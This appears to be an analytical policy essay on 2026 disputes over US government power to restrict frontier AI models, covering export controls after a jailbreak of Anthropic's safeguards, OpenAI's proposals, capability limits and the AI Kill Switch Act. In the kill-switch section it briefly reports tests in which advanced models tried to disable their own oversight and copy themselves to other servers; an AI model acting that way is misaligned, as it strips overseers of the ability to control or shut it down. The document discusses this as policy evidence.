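David Sacks wrote that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, then refused to withdraw a product whose safeguards had failed to block access to Mythos's abilities. As Tom's Hardware reports, he also denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. He said the administration valued the company's technology and would like to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

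A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The official said the government's hands were tied.

The outcome supports part of this defence, since the government lifted the controls after Anthropic built a better classifier. Sacks's charge of inconsistency is weaker, because a company can want a regulator to have the power to recall products and still think a particular recall rests on poor evidence. His account also doesn't fully explain the order against Mythos. Officials reportedly worried about Chinese access to that model, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its talks about the jailbreak.

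The order also clashed with the administration's own trade policy by cutting allies off from the best American model without warning. In July 2025, eleven months before the order, President Trump had created a programme to sell those allies complete packages of American chips, software and models. Companies chosen for the programme get faster reviews of their export licences, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

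In July the White House said that release decisions belong to the companies alone, Axios reported. That is consistent with the June order if the government sees export controls as an emergency power and its ordinary reviews as voluntary. But the administration has not published criteria that developers could use to judge when a voluntary review might lead to emergency controls.

### OpenAI's route from licences to limits

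In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. That month he and two co-founders proposed an international authority for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs*. OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

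By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing something milder, a federal law that Khan (2026) annotates clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Developers would have to submit frontier models to CAISI, the government's testing centre, before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to test models on time. The threat of lawsuits would help enforce the other duties, but OpenAI covers liability in a single principle and never defines the "severe risk" on which it depends.

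OpenAI's reaction to the GPT-5.6 request fits that plan. In a memo quoted by Axios, Altman told employees that releasing the model to a small group first was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. It was willing to let the government test its models, but not to make restricted launches the norm. It also had a commercial reason to object, since it could sell its best model to only about 20 companies.

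Over the following months OpenAI became more willing to accept limits on development itself. In June Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international body able to slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that he wrote that methods for aligning and monitoring models were still too weak for laboratories to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", and that voluntary safety commitments should become mandatory.

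Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, turned this into a lobbying programme in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had declined to support, and gave the recent jump in capabilities as the reason.

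Critics have compared OpenAI's proposals with how its leaders spend their money. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies the AI industry favours. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed to this lobbying in April, but he also thought OpenAI's ideas on audits and incident reports were good.

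### The exchange over capability limits

In November Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Reuters reported the plan on 23 November in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman adopted the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and would relax the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

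The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that laboratories could go below only by proving their safeguards.

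Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, a model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant, and none of this affects the loss of the original model. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit and still make its products much more powerful.

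The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". A movable limit is still useful if a laboratory has to stop until it meets an agreed condition. Downes's objection is strongest while each laboratory judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

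Anthropic also wants to slow frontier AI development, but by a different mix of methods. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines Amodei's principles for legislation, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. In September Anthropic had already published figures on how much of its research AI does, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

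Such limits could be profitable for the companies proposing them. In the earlier example, a new model earned a premium of $2.5 million a day that shrank steadily to zero. If rivals match the model within 60 days, the premium is worth $75 million. If a common limit slows every developer so that the premium lasts 180 days, it is worth $225 million, and customers pay the extra $150 million. The gain disappears if developers outside the agreement catch up, so OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want the limits to apply internationally.

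### Open-weight developers, chip makers and investors

In July a different group of companies organised against restrictions on open-weight models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just appeared, and there was talk in Washington of banning such models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Noqta (2026), they included Microsoft, Meta, the French developer Mistral, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the list later grew to 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI.

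The signatories argue that open models spread innovation and help defenders, and that closed models are not automatically safe because they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They accept that unlawful attempts to copy closed models are a problem, but in Microsoft's copy of the letter they call for targeted legal remedies instead of sweeping restrictions. Willison thought the companies had good reason to worry about a safety-based ban after what happened to Fable.

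Their argument about closed models is sound, but it doesn't answer the main objection to open ones, which is that no government can recall them.

Nearly all the first signatories would gain from more open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs them, and Microsoft rents out servers. Mistral and Meta have published open models of their own. Venture investors own shares in many small companies that need cheap models to build on. Nvidia also profits from closed models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the world needs both open and closed frontier models.

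OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, because a ban on Chinese open models would remove some of its cheapest competitors. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the big developers sincerely supported keeping Chinese models available. Lehane's explanation is that most open models compete on cost, speed and control, not at the frontier. If so, OpenAI gave up little by signing.

### Security experts and trade associations

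On 14 June more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the June order. They said it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They also wanted an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks in future, as quoted by DIGIT.

AI Village, a group that has run public events where people try to break AI safeguards, helped draft the letter and explained its reasons in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026). It accepts that states may regulate their companies, but thinks a standard of perfect resistance would be impossible to apply consistently because determined attackers will get past any safeguard. It also points out that many of the volunteers who maintain widely used software are not Americans. These volunteers were using AI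 to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, so the order took a tool from people whose work also protects American computers.

The signatories had a professional interest in keeping the models, but they also had relevant expertise. Anthropic's later tests supported their view that the reported flaw gave attackers little help. The signatories were less able to judge the intelligence about foreign access to Mythos, because officials had not shared it with them.

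Trade associations mainly wanted predictability. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He objected to one-off licences and improvised decisions, but did not say the government should stay out.

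Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. He said officials had dismissed the risks, failed to hire experts, and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He also said the result was an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but Fable and GPT-5.6 were both on general sale within two weeks.

### The case for a kill switch

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act say that no law guarantees a developer can turn off its most powerful models. In statements collected by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says Congress should close this gap before a crisis forces it to. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to other servers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI regards the bill as a first step and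 says more is needed to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers with good controls will release products sooner and win cautious customers. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to build the controls without a law. The case for requiring them by law rests on the harm that a badly controlled model could do to people who never bought it.

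The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This shows strong support for making developers build an off switch, but it is weaker evidence of whether voters want the Department of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

### Fears of political control

Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, directed his warning about officials extracting concessions from developers at Trump, whose side of politics usually opposes government controls of this kind. Trump had cancelled a Biden-era order on sharing safety tests within hours of taking office, and Loesel complained that Trump was now building something more intrusive. Loesel prefers voluntary CAISI tests, which would need no new law.

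In a June essay, the Foundation for American Innovation criticised the lack of any standard for approval, saying that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get it. An official with no standard to apply can consider a company's politics, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether he has. In January 2026 OpenAI's Brockman gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, while Anthropic was soon fighting the Pentagon in court. OpenAI's gentler treatment in June, when its model was not yet on sale, does not prove favouritism, but published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

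There is less evidence so far for fears of censorship. The government's stated concerns in June were about hacking, and there is no sign that officials asked either company to change a model's political answers. Loesel warns about what a later administration might do with the same power.

Critics also argue that controls will hand foreign markets to China. Lehane replies that people and governments will not adopt AI they don't trust, so strong safeguards help American companies sell abroad. Both effects are possible. Predictable tests would support Lehane's argument, but a sudden order that cuts off every foreigner would give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

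### Where they disagree

The table compares the positions on models that are ready for release or already on sale. OpenAI's row is based on its June plan.

| | Can the government stop a model? | Who decides? | On what basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Yes, under export law | Commerce Department | Its own view of national security |
| Anthropic | Yes, before or after release | A regulator, perhaps through a court | Listed failures or a finding of serious risk |
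| OpenAI | It must test models but cannot veto a release | The developer | A government test with a deadline |
| Kill Switch Act supporters | Yes, after an incident | Department of Homeland Security | A definition in the statute |
| James Madison Institute | Not before release | The developer | Voluntary tests |

Whether governments should have this power depends largely on what happens when a developer refuses to withdraw a model. Voluntary testing works if companies act on bad results. In June Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable when officials asked, which is the best argument for a compulsory power. The best reply is that Anthropic may have been right, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Both points favour a power whose use an independent body can check quickly.

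Finding an independent body is hard in the United States. In the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so a new AI regulator might be no freer from political pressure than the Commerce Department. This strengthens the case for Anthropic's option of requiring the agency to go to court, although judges are slower and know less about AI.

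People also disagree about whether release is the right moment to intervene. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that employees could misuse an unreleased model or an adversary could steal it. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter or so. Reviews would then not depend on launch dates, so they could find dangers earlier and cost developers less in delayed sales.

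### Do positions follow commercial interest?

The most common suspicion is that large developers ask for regulation to keep out new ones. Lehane says the rules should apply only to a handful of rich laboratories and should not entrench them. Khan replies that this protection for new developers depends on a threshold OpenAI has not set. A start-up that reached the frontier would then have to pay for audits and tests, which Khan compares to a tollbooth. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the companies it measures, and established developers would have the most influence over those measurements.

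Anthropic's thresholds are clearer and would exempt most small companies. But the alternative test of $1 billion in annual research spending could cover a well-funded newcomer before it had earned anything. There is a good safety reason to include such a company, since it could build a dangerous model and could afford an audit, but including it would also burden the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

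Other positions also match what each company sells. Chip makers and server companies defend open models. OpenAI prefers a government test that cannot stop a launch, and it wants federal rules to eventually replace state ones, which would reduce its legal costs.

Several cases fit less well. Anthropic has supported a power to block models both before and since the government used one against it. It also says that Congress should override state AI laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as those Anthropic has proposed, so the company may have to obey many sets of rules for longer. Amazon told the government about a flaw in another company's product, although it partly owns that company and earns commission on its sales. OpenAI endorsed bills it had not supported before, although they would add to its duties.

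Commercial motives could explain each of these, since Anthropic might want a reputation for safety and Amazon develops rival models. But this is weak support for the theory, because a company as large as Amazon has enough different interests to explain almost anything it does. Changes of position are better evidence. OpenAI had much the same commercial interests in September as in June, but it became more willing to accept limits as its models improved. This suggests that its leaders' view of the danger had some independent influence.

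Companies may also not say publicly what they think. Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. An adviser to several frontier labs said the labs seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Developers probably disliked the June interventions more than they were willing to say while the government was still reviewing their models.
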